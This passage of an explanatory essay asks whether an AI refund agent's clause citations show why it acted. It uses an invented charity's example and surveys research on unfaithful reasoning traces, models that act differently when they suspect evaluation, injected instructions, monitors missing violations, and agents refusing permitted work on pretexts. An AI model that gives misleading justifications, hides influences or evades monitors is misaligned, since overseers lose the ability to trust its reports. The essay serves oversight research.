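That suits a moderation team, which needs grounds for removing a post but not for leaving one up. It would defeat the purpose of the charity's log, because if most of the 200 decisions comply, most entries would carry no clause, and decision 117 might be among them. The charity would have to ask for the clause that permits an action as well as any clause that forbids it. It could model the wording on OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous content for teenagers, which numbers both the allowed and the forbidden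 cases.

The guide also gives advice that would improve an approved text for any reader. It recommends dropping words such as "generally", stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict, providing a way to refer ambiguous cases to a person, and adding short examples of borderline cases. For clause 4, one such example would be an order placed 31 days ago and delivered 26 days ago. To write it, the manager would have to decide when the 30 days begin.

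In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or word fragments) worked best, though the model gave reasonable output at about 10,000. OpenAI reports that adding further policies to the same prompt caused "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". Twelve short clauses would probably fit within the recommended length, but an organisation with a long staff handbook would have to condense or divide it. The manager would need to approve a condensed version too, because it is a new text.

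OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. It outperformed gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, on this measure. The test scored labels, so it does not measure how often the model would cite the right rule for a correct label. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run. For its own products, the company uses smaller models to select which content to review, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of total computing in some launches.

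A citation from the reviewing model shows that this second model matched the proposed action to the clause. If the model can block payments, its decision also explains why this one went through, but neither the citation nor the decision shows why the agent proposed the refund. For decision 117, a reviewing model that counted from the order date would block the payment, and its disagreement with the agent would expose the ambiguity. If it counted from the delivery date instead, the payment would pass and the ambiguity would stay hidden. The reviewing model can use only the facts it receives, so if the agent passes on only the delivery date, the model cannot count from the order date.

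### A policy engine logs the rule that fired

Before a policy engine can apply clause 4, somebody has to translate the manager's wording into a condition that software can evaluate. When the agent proposes a refund, the engine fills in the facts, evaluates the condition, and logs the name of the rule and the result. The same facts and rules always produce the same result. *Think Before You Act* says that engines of this type, including those built on the open-source Open Policy Agent, achieve high compliance within the scope of their rules but cannot handle situations the rules do not cover.

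*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built to stop agents from obeying instructions that attackers hide in emails and web pages. A language model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks, and revises them after failures. Administrators review the rules, which are then fixed before the agent starts work.

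At run time, the system turns each proposed action into a list of facts. It computes some directly, such as whether the action deletes anything. For others, such as whether a recipient's address came from the user or from an untrusted source, a language model picks a value from a fixed list. The rules then combine these facts. For example, KERNEL-HI-DELETE blocks a deletion unless the user's task included deleting. The record the system keeps for revising its rules contains the action, the facts, the verdict and the reasons, so a reviewer with the same rules could repeat the evaluation.

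Before the rules take effect, a solver looks for a counterexample. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Here the formula is:

∃ r, v : D(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

In this formula, r is a set of facts, v is a verdict, D(r) means the facts form a possible combination, P(r, v) means the rules return v for those facts, and A(r, v) is a safety requirement. If the solver proves that no such r and v exist, the rules cannot break the requirement for any combination of facts in the system. This guarantee depends on A being correct, and somebody also had to write A in code. The solver never compares the rules with a text that a person approved.

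The charity would meet this problem with clause 4. A programmer could translate it in two ways:

- amount ≤ 100 and (request date − order date) ≤ 30
- amount ≤ 100 and (request date − delivery date) ≤ 30

The coded rule blocks decision 117 if it counts from the order, but allows it if it counts from delivery. Either way, the log would show "clause 4" beside an exact result. The manager would recognise her clause number and might assume that the software had applied the clause as she meant it, when it had applied the programmer's interpretation. The log entry therefore needs to give the versions of both the coded rule and the approved text, with a link to each.

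A solver could help here if two people translated the clause separately. It could search for facts for which their versions give different results, such as the dates in decision 117. But if both translators count from delivery, the solver will find no difference.

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the choice of model to draft an agent's rules can greatly affect how many tasks the agent completes. Three language models drafted rules from the same instructions and data. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests under each model's rules, but the same agent completed 53% of its ordinary tasks under one model's rules and only 32% and 28% under the other two. Rules also transferred poorly between benchmarks. On one benchmark, an agent completed 77% of tasks with no rules, 60% with rules developed for that benchmark, and 10% with rules developed for another. Since the models drafted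 rules from tasks and attacks, these figures don't measure how faithfully a model would translate an approved text.

A policy engine can also leave permitted actions without a citation. All 19 rules in the published ActGov catalogue block an action, escalate it or require approval, so when an action goes through, no rule has fired. To have clause 4 cited when a refund is allowed, the charity would have to code it as a permission that the engine must confirm before each refund.

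Once that is done, a log entry citing "clause 4" shows that the coded rule returned "allow" for the logged facts. If the agent had no other way to pay, this is strong evidence of why the payment was possible. The agent may still have proposed the refund for an unrelated reason, such as an insistent email from the buyer.

### A model annotates the record afterwards

The charity could also let the agent work without citing anything and have another model add the clauses in the morning. That model would read each entry together with the approved text, name a clause, give a verdict and quote the words in the record that support it. This requires no change to the agent and works on old logs, but it cannot stop a payment.

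In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of judgement on text written by language models. They generated 3,433 requests that conflict with clauses of fifteen Russian-language codes of professional ethics, and gave a sample to models in fourteen configurations. Another model received one clause, the professional situation, the request and the answer, and judged whether the answer conflicted with the clause. If it found a conflict, it also had to quote the offending words. Its judgements about conflict scored 0.915 for agreement with labels that specialists had settled, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

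Software can check such a quotation by searching for it in the text. Anichkov and colleagues did this for 1,343 findings that an answer had broken a prohibition. The search found 62.3% of the quotations word for word, and 93.7% after they allowed for formatting and partial matches, short of their 95% target. Of the quotations that failed the strict search, 288 differed only in formatting and 133 were shortened or reordered. The other 85, about one in sixteen of all the quotations, did not occur in the answer. A strict search would therefore have rejected nearly five usable quotations for every one that was missing from the answer.

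A genuine quotation will pass the search but can still support the wrong verdict. An annotating model could quote "delivered 9 August" from the entry for decision 117 and find that the refund complies, or quote "ordered 4 August" and find a violation.

The judge did worse with incomplete records. It was told to answer "unclear" if an answer broke off early and it would otherwise have reported that something was absent, such as a conflict or a refusal. In 123 of 126 verdicts on truncated answers, it reported an absence anyway. An annotating model that made the same error would mark a refund as compliant when the record lacks the date needed to tell. Ordinary software could prevent this by checking for the required fields first and returning "undecidable" itself if any were missing.

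Anichkov and colleagues also checked whether the judge had used the clause. In 300 findings of conflict, they replaced the clause with one from another profession's code, and 91% of the verdicts changed to "not violated". When the replacement came from the same code, only 69% did. Overlap between neighbouring clauses explains part of that gap, since a person who read thirty of the same-code replacements found that nine did apply to the answer. The judge never had to choose a clause, but the charity's annotating model would have to pick one of twelve. It might pick a related clause that supports the same verdict, and the manager would then amend the wrong wording.

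A later reader's annotation of "clause 4" on decision 117 shows that the reader could fit the decision under that clause. The reader could have written the same annotation even if the agent had never received the approved text. The charity should store annotations as separate entries that record who wrote them and when. Adding them to the original entry would break the hash chain and make it look as though the agent had cited the clause.

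### Cost, vague clauses and typical failures

| Who attaches the clause | What "clause 4" beside decision 117 shows | Cost for 200 decisions | Clauses 7 and 9, which need judgement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, before acting | The model wrote down the clause before it paid | About two minutes of added delay, at the measured average of 0.65 seconds | Can apply them | A relevant clause stands beside a wrong conclusion |
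| A reviewing model, before the action | A second reader found that the clause allowed the refund | At least 200 more model calls, each delaying an action | Can apply them | It shares the agent's reading, or receives only the agent's selection of facts |
| A policy engine, before the action | The coded rule returned "allow" for these facts | Usually milliseconds per check, plus the work of translating and maintaining the rules | Only after a person or a model has reduced the judgement to a fixed value | The code differs from the clause |
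| An annotating model, afterwards | A later reader could fit the refund under the clause | 200 model calls in the morning, with no delay at night | Can apply them | It comes too late, invents a quotation or overlooks a missing fact |

The policy engine is the cheapest to run and the hardest to extend to vague clauses. A coded version of clause 9 would need a fact such as "irreversible commitment: yes or no". If a language model supplies that value, the engine will apply the rule to it exactly, but the log will show only "no", and the manager needs to see the sentence in the email that led to that answer.

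A language model can try to apply any clause, but some clauses contain nothing to apply. Anichkov and colleagues read 745 clauses from professional codes and found that 34% contained no norm and another 15% used evaluative words without content that anyone could state. A model asked to cite a clause for every decision could cite one of these, and no reviewer could show that the citation was wrong. Before the charity's agent starts work, the manager could test each of the twelve clauses by trying to describe a decision that would break it.

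Like Sterling's ledger, the three methods that work before an action miss a refund request that the agent silently drops. The charity could fix this by making "refuse refund" an action that the agent must request like any other. An annotating model can attach a clause to a silent refusal only if the refusal left an entry in the log.

The charity can use different methods for different clauses. Once the manager has settled the starting date, a policy engine is the best choice for clause 4, because the rest is arithmetic. For clauses 7 and 9, the agent could cite a clause before acting and an annotating model could read the same record in the morning. The second reading is useful only if it is independent, so the charity should consider hiding the agent's citation and reasoning from the annotating model. The evidence that this would make a difference is mixed. When Anichkov and colleagues removed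 two fields that hinted at how each request threatened its clause, a net 6% of verdicts shifted towards "no violation". But in a small test of an earlier version, hints that contradicted the answer changed none of 40 verdicts.

Each citation should also record which component attached it and when. For decision 117, the log might show that the agent cited clause 4 at 02:14 and counted from the delivery date, and that the annotating model cited the same clause at 06:30 and counted from the order date. A program that compared only the clause numbers would report agreement. The manager would learn of the ambiguity only if the program also compared the starting dates and verdicts.

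## Does the cited clause show why the agent acted?

Whichever component wrote "clause 4" beside decision 117, the manager can open version 3 of the approved text to check whether the clause exists, and compare its wording with the logged dates and amount to check whether it supports the refund. Neither check shows whether the agent would have paid the refund without clause 4. The citation is faithful only if the decision depended on that clause.

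Suppose the invented charity's agent pays any refund under 100 euros when the buyer's email sounds angry, and then looks for a clause that fits. It would cite clause 4 for decision 117. The clause exists, and on one reading it permits the payment. An agent that had read clause 4 and counted the days could write the same entry. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) points out that a model can also invent a citation while its verdict follows the real rule. Checking that a citation is genuine therefore doesn't show whether the decision depended on the rule.

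### An experiment that swapped the law and kept the facts

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it cites. They used seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the facts of a legal case and told it to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict. Then they replaced the authority and reran the case with the same facts.

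In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. One prompt asks whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The other asks about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model whose verdict follows the article should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

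The researchers used four datasets. ECHR contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In SCOTUS, a model decides whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to a given area of law, such as criminal procedure. In ContractNLI, it decides whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation. The researchers swapped the article in ECHR, the area of law in SCOTUS and the obligation in ContractNLI. In CaseHOLD, the model chooses which of five legal rulings completes an excerpt from a US decision, and the researchers replaced only the name of the precedent, with "Doe v. Roe".

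The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed much less reliably. The ranges below run from the least to the most sensitive model.

| Dataset | Verdict changed, all tested cases | Verdict changed, cases where the right answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| SCOTUS | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| ContractNLI | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
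| CaseHOLD | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

The figures for all cases are hard to interpret because two authorities can lead to the same verdict. The right-hand column avoids this problem by covering only cases where the correct answer is yes for one authority and no for the other, so a model that judged both correctly would change its verdict every time.

Part of the shortfall could be ordinary error. A model that used the article but judged each question correctly 80% of the time would change its verdict in 68% of these cases, if its errors were independent. A model that guessed at random would change it in half. But error probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Qwen3-8B was right in 88.9% of the ECHR cases it answered, which by the same arithmetic predicts a change in about 80%. It changed its verdict in 48.1%, although the two figures come from different samples.

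The figures were lowest on CaseHOLD, but that is weak evidence that the models ignored the precedent. The rest of the excerpt may contain enough information to pick the right ruling without the precedent's name. Sadhu and colleagues concede that their test cannot distinguish a redundant authority from an ignored one.

Verdicts can also change for no legal reason. To estimate how often, the researchers reworded the ECHR question but kept its meaning, the article and the facts the same. Five models changed their verdicts in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases after the rewording and in 31.0% to 58.6% when the article changed, so swapping the article had some effect beyond rewording. The results were less clear when the researchers substituted a placeholder with no legal standing. Between 10.0% and 51.7% of ECHR verdicts changed, and two of the five models changed their verdicts more often with the placeholder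 than with the real article.

Citing a clause before acting is poor evidence that the action depended on it. Sadhu and colleagues decoded each model's internal state at the end of every sentence to see when its verdict settled. In the ECHR cases, no model settled on a verdict before naming the article, which it usually did in its opening sentence. The method may have been too coarse to detect an earlier decision. But even if the models did name the article first, many of their verdicts stayed the same when the article changed. So a manager who sees clause 4 cited in the log before a payment still can't tell whether the agent paid because of that clause.

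Text in the case file strongly influenced the verdicts. When the researchers added a fake "registry note" with an instruction to find a violation, the models did so in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. They would often have found a violation without the note, which changed the verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. Similarly, an agent might issue a refund because a buyer's email contained an instruction to do so, and still cite clause 4 as the reason.

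The experiment is small. Most comparisons used 30 cases, and the ContractNLI cases where the answer should change numbered only 10 to 12. The lowest ECHR result, 31.0%, has a 95% interval of 13.8% to 48.3%. The experiment included no frontier models or agents with tools. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest SCOTUS figure, 76.7%, but changed only 40.0% of its ECHR verdicts, so it is unclear how larger systems would behave.

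The prompts also required a citation, which inflates the naming rate. This matters less for a clause-citing log, which also requires one. More seriously, asking about another article changes the legal question as well as the authority. The charity can avoid this by editing clause 4 and asking the agent what to do about the same refund request.

### The swap test on decision 117

To run the test, the charity cuts the limit in clause 4 from 30 days to 14 and gives the agent the same email, order record and dates, with the payment tool disconnected. The request is now too late whether the agent counts 31 days from the order or 26 from delivery, so an agent that follows the text should refuse. Raising the limit to 60 days would permit the refund on either reading, so a second decision to pay would not show whether the agent followed the clause.

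Four results are possible:

- The agent refuses and cites clause 4. This is good evidence that the payment depended on the limit.
- The agent pays and still cites clause 4. The limit in the text did not control the decision. The agent may have followed a 30-day custom learned in training, or reacted to the buyer's tone.
- The agent pays and cites another clause. The refund had a second possible support, which could have hidden real reliance on clause 4. To find out, the charity would have to change both clauses at once.
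- The agent asks the manager. The new wording affected its behaviour, but the agent may only have found a 14-day limit unusual, without comparing it with the dates.

One run of each version is too few to settle whether an explanation is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how models explain themselves, notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input. The charity could run the agent 20 times each with the original clause, a reworded 30-day clause and the 14-day clause. If the agent pays in 19, 18 and 1 of these runs respectively, the payment clearly depends on the limit. If it pays in 19, 18 and 17, the 14-day limit made little more difference than rewording. Even zero payments in 20 runs would be compatible with a true payment rate of up to about 14%.

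Smaller changes to the time limit can test which date the agent counts from. If it pays under a 26-day limit and refuses under a 25-day limit, it is probably counting from delivery. No outside record could confirm this.

Testing every decision this way would take 12,000 runs for each night's log. The charity could instead test three typical cases for each clause. At 60 runs per case, the twelve clauses would need 2,160 runs, which is about the number of decisions the agent makes in eleven nights. The charity would have to repeat the tests when it changed the model. For clause 9, the replacement could permit binding commitments of up to one year, and one test case could be a supplier's offer of a six-month contract. These tests would show how the agent usually treats each clause, which is weaker evidence about decision 117 than a test of that decision.

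An agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI experiment in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work. The charity should therefore make its test cases look like ordinary requests, with realistic emails and order numbers.

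### When several rules give the same answer

The manager needs a swap test because the original decision doesn't contain enough information to identify the rule behind it. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) states this limit formally for answers about public rules. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked for Oklahoma's July 2025 income limit for parents under Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It wrongly answered 41%, which was Iowa's current limit, Oklahoma's limit in 2018, and Oklahoma's limit in 2022 under a different counting convention. The answer doesn't show which of these, if any, the model drew on.

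Feng proves that if documented rules from two sources both give the model's answer, no procedure that uses only the question, the answer and the list of documented rules can tell which source the model used. The procedure receives the same inputs whichever source the model used, so it must return the same result. If it names one source, it is wrong whenever the model used the other.

A wrong answer often matches more than one source. Feng studied wrong answers that models repeated when asked the same question again, 62 from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 68 from GPT-5.6 Sol. When the list of rules included Oklahoma-style historical records for each state back to 2018, 35 and 38 of these answers, respectively, matched at least two sources.

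The apparent source of a wrong answer also depended on how many possible sources were on the list. At first, 37 of Claude's wrong answers matched only values from other states, which suggested that the model had confused one state with another. After Feng added more of each state's own records to the list, that number fell to 8. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 47 to 15. A manager who compares decisions only with her twelve clauses could similarly attribute a decision to a clause when it came from a habit learned in training, because that habit is not on her list.

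Feng's data cover one policy area and only wrong numerical answers. The framework also makes no claim about what happens inside a model. But Feng notes that yes-or-no questions make the ambiguity worse, since many rules share each answer, and the same reasoning applies to a correct decision to pay or refuse. In the invented example, at least three rules would explain decision 117:

| Rule the agent might follow | Decision 117 as logged | Same request, limit cut to 14 days | Original text, request 40 days after delivery |
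|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 as written, counted from delivery | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| A 30-day custom from training, counted from delivery | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Pay anything up to 100 euros | Pay | Pay | Pay |

The logged decision fits all three rules. Cutting the limit would show whether the agent followed the written clause or one of the other two rules, and the late request would distinguish between those two. Testing for another rule, such as "pay when the buyer sounds angry", would require a calm email. The charity can rule out only explanations that somebody has thought of, so it cannot show that no others remain.

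### What reasoning traces disclose

Feng's result leaves open whether extra evidence, such as a reasoning trace in the log, could identify the rule. If the trace for decision 117 reads "26 days since delivery, limit 30, so pay", the manager has a reason to believe that the agent used clause 4. The strength of that reason depends on whether such traces show what determines an answer.

Early results were discouraging. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model and the dataset. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers planted hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the unfaithful reasoning traces in that experiment were longer than the faithful ones, so a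 manager should not take a long explanation as a sign of honesty.

Exame also reports a reply from Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures classified more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test as faithful. Leaving out an influence is therefore different from inventing a false reason. The manager still needs to know about omitted influences, such as an angry email that shaped the calculation.

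Researchers now often ask the more practical question of whether a reader can catch misbehaviour from the available evidence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading reasoning traces for this purpose but warned that the ability to do so might easily be lost.

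Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a readable trace can mislead:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes plausible reasons for it.
- The model needs to write something in order to compute the answer, but the words do not describe the computation.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words.

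No single test detects all three. Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

The most detailed recent evidence from a developer is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one type of test, OpenAI planted information in a task, and a second model had to work out from the trace whether that information had influenced the answer. Averaged over this and other types of test, Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often left them empty or nearly empty.

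In two tests, planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave an "independent-looking rationale" even when they were long. The tests did not instruct the model to hide anything. An agent that paid because of an angry email and then wrote a neat calculation under clause 4 would produce the same kind of record.

However, the system card also reports that Astra's final answers disclosed the planted influence more often than its predecessor's did in a health test that included patients' opinions and in a test with encoded questions. The health test was one of the two in which Astra's long traces concealed more. An agent writes a clause citation for a reader, as it does a final answer, so citations do not necessarily conceal more when traces do. But OpenAI did not test whether models cite rules faithfully.

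A trace can also state the real reason in words that make it easy to miss. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would work faithfully from a source when asked to. In 65.1% of Claude's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it, while 81.3% of DeepSeek-V3's traces were faithful. Someone who read one of these Claude traces without the original instruction would see responsible reasoning and might miss that the model had replaced its task with another. Similarly, the charity's agent could refuse a permitted refund "to protect the charity's funds". That sounds prudent, and the manager would have to check the approved text to see that no clause supports it.

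Whether traces help a reviewer overall depends on the setting. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Exame reports a contrary result from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of violations by GPT-6 Astra when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full trace. The published account gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, and AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. The result at least shows that a persuasive trace could make a reviewer miss more violations.

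Traces may become less useful as models improve. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. Decision 117 requires one subtraction and two comparisons. A frontier model can probably decide it without writing anything, so any trace it writes may not affect the payment.

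In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale, but it relies on measures it calls imperfect proxies. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than it anticipated. However, Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning are improving in its more powerful models, and that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible. Outsiders cannot easily replicate either result.

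### Whether a justification is enough

The manager might reply that she doesn't need to know what caused a decision. Whether the refund was proper depends on whether clause 4 permits it, whatever the agent's reason for paying it. She can check the clause against the dates in a minute, whereas a swap test takes dozens of runs.

This reply is right about many individual acts. She needs the facts and the correct reading of the clause to decide whether to reclaim 90 euros or apologise to a buyer. If the question is whether the agent sent personal data without permission, she needs the email and the approval record. The agent's motive would not change either answer.

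The reply is weaker where a clause leaves the agent a choice. Clause 4 allows refunds but doesn't require them, so the agent can comply by either paying or refusing. If the agent refused buyers with foreign-sounding names more often than others, each refusal would still pass a check against clause 4. The manager could discover the pattern only by comparing requests that differed in little but the name, which tests what caused the decisions.

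Justification also fails as a guide to the next decision. The manager reads only a few of the 200 entries and has to trust that the agent treats similar cases in the same way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's stated reasons help with such predictions. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people or situations, for example a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Another model then predicted the judgement on a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

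gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 9 of the 30 points available, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the actual gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Stated reasons therefore help predict future behaviour, which is the best evidence here for recording them.

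However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, which justified that choice. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to the principle it had cited.

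Mayne and colleagues also looked for characteristics that affect models' predictions but are missing from their explanations. When models predicted people's income, their explanations were more often misleading if the cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. That is mildly reassuring about hidden bias, though these models were classifying short descriptions and had no approved text to follow. The charity would still have to test its own agent with different buyers' names.

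A justification is least useful when the manager wants to fix the text. Suppose she cuts the limit in clause 4 to 14 days, and the agent keeps paying refunds after 26 days because it follows a 30-day custom. The new entries would violate the amended clause, so she would see the fault. But if she assumed that the agent had misread her wording, she might rewrite clause 4 several times without effect. If she had run a swap test before the amendment, she would have known to check the agent's instructions or its model instead.

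For clause 4, she could also build the dependence into the system by sending every refund through a policy engine. Changing the coded limit would then change which refunds go out, whatever the agent's reasons for proposing them. Clauses 7 and 9 need judgement, so she couldn't code them this way and would have to rely on swap tests.

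## Do different readers apply the same clause in the same way?

A swap test can show that the agent's payment depended on clause 4, but not that the agent understood the clause as the manager meant it. When she checks decision 117 against the approved text, she assumes the agent reads it as she does. If one of them counts the 30 days from delivery and the other from the order, both can subtract correctly and reach opposite verdicts. If she doesn't notice that the clause has two readings, she could easily conclude that the agent made a mistake in paying the refund.

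### Measuring disagreement among model readers

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed methods that lawyers use to limit disagreement about statutes. They took 56 principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models and reworded each as a requirement on a chatbot's reply. Five open-weight models then read real chat conversations and judged whether the reply complied, answering yes or no.

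The researchers measured disagreement with entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of readers who gave verdict y. If all five models agree, D is 0. If one disagrees, D is about 0.72, and if they split three to two, D is about 0.97. An even split among a larger panel would give 1, the maximum for two verdicts.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. A rule requiring replies to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment divided the panel in 94% of conversations, compared with 24% for a rule about opposing torture and slavery.

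These figures probably overstate how unclear the rules are, because the models could not answer "not applicable" and most chats have nothing to do with equality or torture. A reader who has to say whether a cake recipe "recognizes" universal equality can defend either answer. The charity would have the same trouble if it asked whether each of its 200 decisions complied with all twelve clauses.

He et al. first tried to reduce disagreement by telling the models how to read, using twelve strategies adapted from the canons that judges use to interpret statutes. For example, "narrow" reading follows the plain meaning of the words, "broad" reading follows the rule's purpose, and "omitted case" reading does not extend the rule to cases it does not cover. On the five most disputed rules, the best strategy for each rule cut average entropy by 25% to 33%, but no strategy worked for every rule. Broad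 reading lowered entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but for a rule about preferring human control, entropy was 0.66 with broad reading and 0.64 with no instruction.

Without instructions, the models tended to read clauses broadly. A broad reader of clause 4 might count from delivery, reasoning that buyers need time to inspect what they bought. A narrow reader couldn't tell from the plain meaning of "within 30 days" which date to count from.

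### Rewriting the rules, and whether they kept their meaning

The second approach was to change the rules. One model judged each reply twelve times, once under each strategy, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules that divided these twelve readings most. The researchers compared two ways of rewriting:

- With prompting alone, the smaller model saw three hard cases and proposed ten new versions per round, for up to ten rounds. The version with the lowest entropy went through to the next round.
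- With reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the smaller model to write better versions. Agreement among the twelve readings made up 80% of the reward, and closeness to the original wording made up 20%.

The best acceptable rewrites lowered entropy on 5,000 new conversations from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. But the twelve readers were one model playing twelve roles, so the result doesn't show that models from different companies would apply the new wording in the same way.

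Seven people then scored each rewrite 1 if it mostly kept the rule's meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. A majority found the meaning preserved for only one of the five rules rewritten by prompting, but for all five when a model trained on all the rules together rewrote them.

A system that rewards agreement alone can produce rules that are easy to apply consistently but unrelated to their original purpose. In one failure, the prompted model took a rule requiring replies to minimise long-term risks for humanity and rewrote it to require at least one original song or rhyme that promotes safety.

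Even a rewrite that passed could change which replies comply. One rewrite changed a rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture into a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it. A reply that never mentions torture clearly meets the second version and arguably breaks the first. This may be why the second version caused so little disagreement.

He et al. concede that consistent judgements may still differ from what the rule's author intended. Changing clause 4 to say either "30 days from the order" or "30 days from delivery" would remove the disagreement over decision 117. An automatic rewriter would have no reason to prefer the wording the manager meant, so she has to choose.

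### How kappa corrects for chance

Most other studies of agreement report kappa, which measures how far readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two readers and estimates chance agreement from how often each reader gives each verdict. Fleiss' kappa is the usual version for three or more readers and estimates chance agreement from their pooled verdicts.

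Suppose the manager and a colleague each check the charity's 200 decisions. Each finds ten violations, but only five are the same, so they agree on 190 decisions, or 95%. If each had picked ten decisions at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%, because both would have left nearly all the decisions unpicked. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. This lower figure better reflects that the reviewers disagree about ten of the fifteen decisions that either flagged.

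The correction can also mislead. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) explains that when nearly every case has the same label, chance agreement approaches 1 and kappa becomes uninformative. In an extreme case from Anichkov and colleagues' study of professional ethics, a single label made up 98.2% of the annotators' judgements on one scale. Kappa was 0.000, although even the least consistent pair of annotators agreed on 94.9% of cases. If the charity's agent rarely breaks a clause, the manager should look at the raw counts as well as kappa.

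### The same rule in four grammatical forms

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests whether a rule's grammar and language affect how models apply it. Han and Kim used twelve criteria for judging a counsellor's behaviour in a support conversation, and wrote each in four forms, in both Korean and English. The affirmative and negated forms have the same meaning, as do the conditional form and the form with an exception.

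Six low-cost models served as judges, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They read 60 translated conversations and 144 short invented ones, and answered "met", "violated" or "not applicable". Invented cases for the same criterion differed by a single sentence from the client. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa between models from different providers on these cases.

| Form | Example, shortened | Korean rules | English rules |
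|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | The counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | If the client has not declined a summary, the counsellor gives one | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exception | The counsellor gives a summary, except where the client has declined one | 0.60 | 0.73 |

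Across the whole experiment, the odds of disagreement were 5.6 times as high for the three more complex forms as for the affirmative one. Agreement was also lower with Korean rules than with English ones. In a matched comparison on the invented cases, kappa was 0.55 with Korean rules and 0.71 with English rules when the models gave only a verdict. When they wrote a one-sentence rationale first, kappa rose to 0.64 with Korean rules and 0.78 with English rules. Neither the rationales nor paired examples, one that met the rule and one that broke it, closed the gap between the languages.

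A model can return the wrong verdict even when its rationale is correct. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised, but returned "violated" under the negated Korean rule.

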